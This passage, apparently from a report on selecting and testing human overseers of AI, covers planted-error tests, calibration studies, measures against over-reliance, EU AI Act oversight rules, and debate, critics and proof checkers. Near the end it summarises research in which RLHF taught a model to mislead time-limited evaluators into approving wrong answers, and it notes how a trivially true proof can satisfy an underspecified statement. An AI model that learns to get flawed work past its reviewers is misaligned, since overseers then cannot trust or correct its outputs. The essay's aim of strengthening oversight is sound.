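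A test in which half the outputs are wrong will probably make candidates look better than they would be when supervising a model that is right 98% of the time. Screeners miss a larger share of banned items when such items are rare, because they become more inclined to pass a bag. But if only one output in 50 contains a planted error, a candidate has to check 5,000 outputs to see 100 errors. It is more practical to use a shorter test for hiring and then keep planting occasional errors in the real work, where results can build up over months. This might also keep people alert, as seeing a single failure did in the space capsule experiment.

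*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for making the test cases: establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy and introduce a single known error. The procedure also compares neutral conditions with conditions that explicitly call for an audit, and requires reviewers to recompute quantities and quote the place where the answer goes wrong. Testing overseers under both conditions would help separate two explanations of poor performance. An overseer who finds 30% of the errors in ordinary use and 80% when told to look for them has enough skill but isn't using it, while one who finds 30% in both cases needs more training or a different role.

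Requiring candidates to show where an answer goes wrong is useful because an employer can learn little from their confidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect. Others saw evidence of it but misread it, as some of the capsule students did. An employer who looked only at whether candidates ran a check would give many of these participants credit.

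A candidate may also use another AI to find the planted error. In a job where overseers can use such tools, banning them from the test makes little sense, but the test then has to show what the person adds. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of simply sending in an AI's work the "AI floor". If candidates who can't do the human part of a task fall back on copying, the chance of success is

P = floor + (1 − floor) × chance of doing the human part

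and each question's information about the person shrinks by a factor of 1 − floor ÷ P. Suppose that the AI alone passes 60% of the time and a candidate passes 80%. The factor is 1 − 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or a quarter, so the test needs four times as many questions to measure that person equally precisely.

Peh and colleagues therefore recommend running the AI alone on every question beforehand, using the best low-effort strategy they can think of, and repeating this whenever the model changes. They ran about 700 simulations for a test called the SIAA Standard and found that many familiar ways of making a task hard did not stop a current model working alone. In trials of the grading, one of 155 plain copiers passed. They also make a serious failure cap the score instead of just lowering it, which suits oversight because an overseer who corrects 50 misspellings but approves a tenfold overdose shouldn't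 score well.

### Knowing one's own limits

An overseer who disagrees with a model has to decide whose judgment to trust, which takes some knowledge of how good their own judgment is. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested whether this self-knowledge matters separately from ability. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces, half of them of people over 21, and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Two thirds of the participants also saw an AI's probability for half of the photographs, and the researchers told them that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

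Ability was the share of photographs a participant got right without AI. Calibration was how closely the participant's average confidence matched that share. Most participants (79.5%) were overconfident, and across the whole sample, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. The table shows the gains, calculated from the published regression, for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

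| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | +10 points | +7 points |
| High ability | +5 points | +3 points |

Employers should care more about final accuracy than about the gain from AI, though, because able people start from a higher level. In the same regression, an extra standard deviation of ability was worth about 4 points of accuracy without AI, while an extra standard deviation of calibration (how well people knew their own ability) was worth almost nothing. With AI, calibration mattered nearly as much as ability, at 1.5 points compared with 1.8.

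Overconfident people did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it, and underconfident people did relatively worse where the AI was wrong. An employer who hires confident people to reduce over-reliance may therefore get more under-reliance instead.

Low-ability participants also tended to be the worst calibrated. This fits the original Dunning-Kruger pattern better than a peak at intermediate skill, though the same objection about luck applies.

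Overseers need to know which answers to doubt, and calibration does not measure this. A person who reports 70% confidence on every photograph and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but is equally confident in the right and wrong answers. A selection test should record confidence on each case and check whether it is higher when the candidate is right.

Caplin and colleagues suggest training people's calibration, and cite studies in which sessions of less than an hour improved it. One study they cite, by Haddara and Rahnev, found that feedback on perceptual decisions reduced bias but left sensitivity unchanged. Training may well be able to teach people how often they are wrong without helping them tell which of their judgments are wrong.

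### What helps, and whom

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual measures against over-reliance:

- have people make their own judgment before they see the recommendation;
- require a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing;
- leave enough time to think;
- audit a sample of the cases where the overseer agreed;
- train overseers on cases that are known to be wrong.

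It adds that overruling the system must carry no career cost, for example when managers reward people for the number of cases they close.

These measures probably work in different ways. Asking people for a reason when they agree makes accepting more work, so it should mainly lower their threshold for objecting. Judging first gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, which can help them tell right answers from wrong ones, but only if they can produce a decent answer alone. Dev would gain little from it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds that the benefits of training overseers and of showing them the system's confidence appear inconsistent across studies. One reason could be that the studies tested people with different levels of skill.

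A measure can even push two kinds of user in opposite directions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) found this with an AI that sometimes declined to answer. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, each time choosing an option before seeing the AI's recommendation. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions, and the instructions presented this as deliberate. The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

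| Perceived financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between the groups, although the fall among people who rated themselves lower could be due to chance. Sometimes withholding advice seems mostly to have kept self-rated experts from ignoring the AI. When their own first answers were poor, those who always received advice became less willing to take it over the session (from 57% to 41%), while those whose AI sometimes declined to advise did not. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's view with one's own. Self-rated experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes declined, but by the paper's estimate, this reduction accounts for only about 2 points of the increase.

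Actual accuracy did not predict who discounted advice. An employer who chose overseers by how expert they feel would therefore select people who discount advice, whether or not they have reason to.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the experiment tested under-reliance and can't show whether self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice. The AI also declined at random, whereas a real system would ideally decline when it was likely to be wrong. That would remove some errors before they reached the overseer, but people might then trust the answers it did give too much.

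### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated on 27 July 2026, companies that supply such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Suppliers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

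The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market by those dates generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. For systems that public authorities use, suppliers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

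The amendment left the wording of both articles unchanged but weakened a related duty that already applies. The original Article 4 required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The new version requires them only to take measures to support it (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Another new provision allows the Commission to limit requirements such as Article 14 for certain products whose own safety rules protect people at least as well.

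The Act doesn't define the necessary competence. It sets no share of errors that overseers should catch, no limit on needless objections and no test of whether they can do the task themselves. Official standards could fill in the detail, but the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers suppliers' quality management. The rest were still in development.

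*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways regulators could check human oversight. A checklist would ask whether the overseer has heard about over-reliance, has had training and has a stop button. An empirical test would put overseers to work for a while and count the errors they detect and correctly overrule. The checklist is cheap, but Dev could tick every box on it. Testing is expensive, needs people who know how to run experiments, and may need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with testing where a checklist leaves doubt.

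Awareness that a system can be wrong is a particularly weak criterion for choosing overseers. The medical students in the prescribing experiment knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong but still followed most of the false ones. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's duty of awareness is hard to enforce, and that its focus on suppliers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the screen, but it doesn't decide how many cases an overseer has to clear in a day.

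The Act comes closest to a procedural safeguard in its rule on remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although law can waive this for police and border control. If each would catch 60% of false matches and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 84%. But people who look at the same plausible match will tend to miss the same errors, so the real figure would be lower.

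### When the model is better than its overseer

Many AI systems are built to make better decisions than human experts, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* observes that this calls the whole idea of human oversight into question. In the experiment by Caplin and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and 68% of the people who had its help would have done better by copying its answers.

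An overseer's position relative to the model can change completely even if the overseer doesn't change. Suppose an overseer gets 88% of yes/no questions right and makes mistakes that are unrelated to the model's.

| | Model right 75% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, person wrong | 9.0% of cases | 11.4% of cases |
| Model wrong, person right | 22.0% of cases | 4.4% of cases |
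| Person right, when the two disagree | 71% | 28% |

Compared with the weaker model, this person is an expert and should usually overrule it when they disagree. After an upgrade, the same person is wrong in nearly three quarters of the disagreements. Overruling the model can still help if the person chooses the right moments. If they correct half of the model's errors that they can see (2.2% of cases), they improve on the model's accuracy only if they wrongly overrule it in fewer than one in five of the disagreements where it is right.

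*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a signal detection model, in which accepting more advice improves results once the AI is more accurate than the person. Whether someone's skill counts as "intermediate" therefore depends partly on the AI they use. Today's expert may be a middle or low performer relative to next year's AI, so passing a test with one system is weak evidence that a person can oversee its successor.

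Weaker judges can still contribute if they judge independently. Suppose the person who is right 88% of the time and the model that is right 95% of the time answer separately, and a second person, also right 88% of the time and working alone, decides when they disagree. If all three make unrelated mistakes, the final answer is right 97.5% of the time, more often than any of them alone. That figure is optimistic because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone, and the arrangement takes one person's time on every case and a second person's on about 16% of them. But it suggests that a less accurate person can add more by answering alone than by reading the model's answer and agreeing with it.

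When agents carry out long jobs, there may be no single answer to compare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the agents as they work. That requires overseers who can follow the work as fast as the agent does it.

Training can also make a model harder to oversee. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used a common method that rewards a model for answers that people approve of, and gave evaluators a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the model no better at answering questions about long texts or at programming, but evaluators' rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The models are long out of date, but the result shows a weakness in planted-error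 tests, because errors that a test designer writes may be easier to spot than errors from a model that has learned what gets past reviewers.

One response is to give overseers an AI critic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, partly on bugs that people had planted. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. These overseers still have to tell good criticism from bad, so they can over-rely on the critic too.

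In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could support their arguments with verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. However, these judges lacked information, not necessarily skill. Almost anyone can use a quotation to settle a dispute about a story, but few people could do the same for a proof in algebraic geometry.

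In mathematics, another solution is to use a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, people can rely on the result without following the argument, no matter how much better the model is at mathematics. Nobody has to judge whether the proof looks convincing, so a persuasive mistake is no more likely to be accepted than an obvious one.

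Someone still has to check that the model proved the right statement. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of names, with a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A useless program that always returns an empty list would have a valid proof, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The statement should also have required the output to contain exactly the names that went in.

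Reading a statement like this is far easier than following a long proof, so proof checking lets people oversee much stronger models than they otherwise could. But a statement in advanced mathematics can depend on dozens of formal definitions, any of which may differ slightly from what mathematicians mean by the term. Whoever checks them needs to know the field well enough to notice a missing condition, even if they could never have found the proof.
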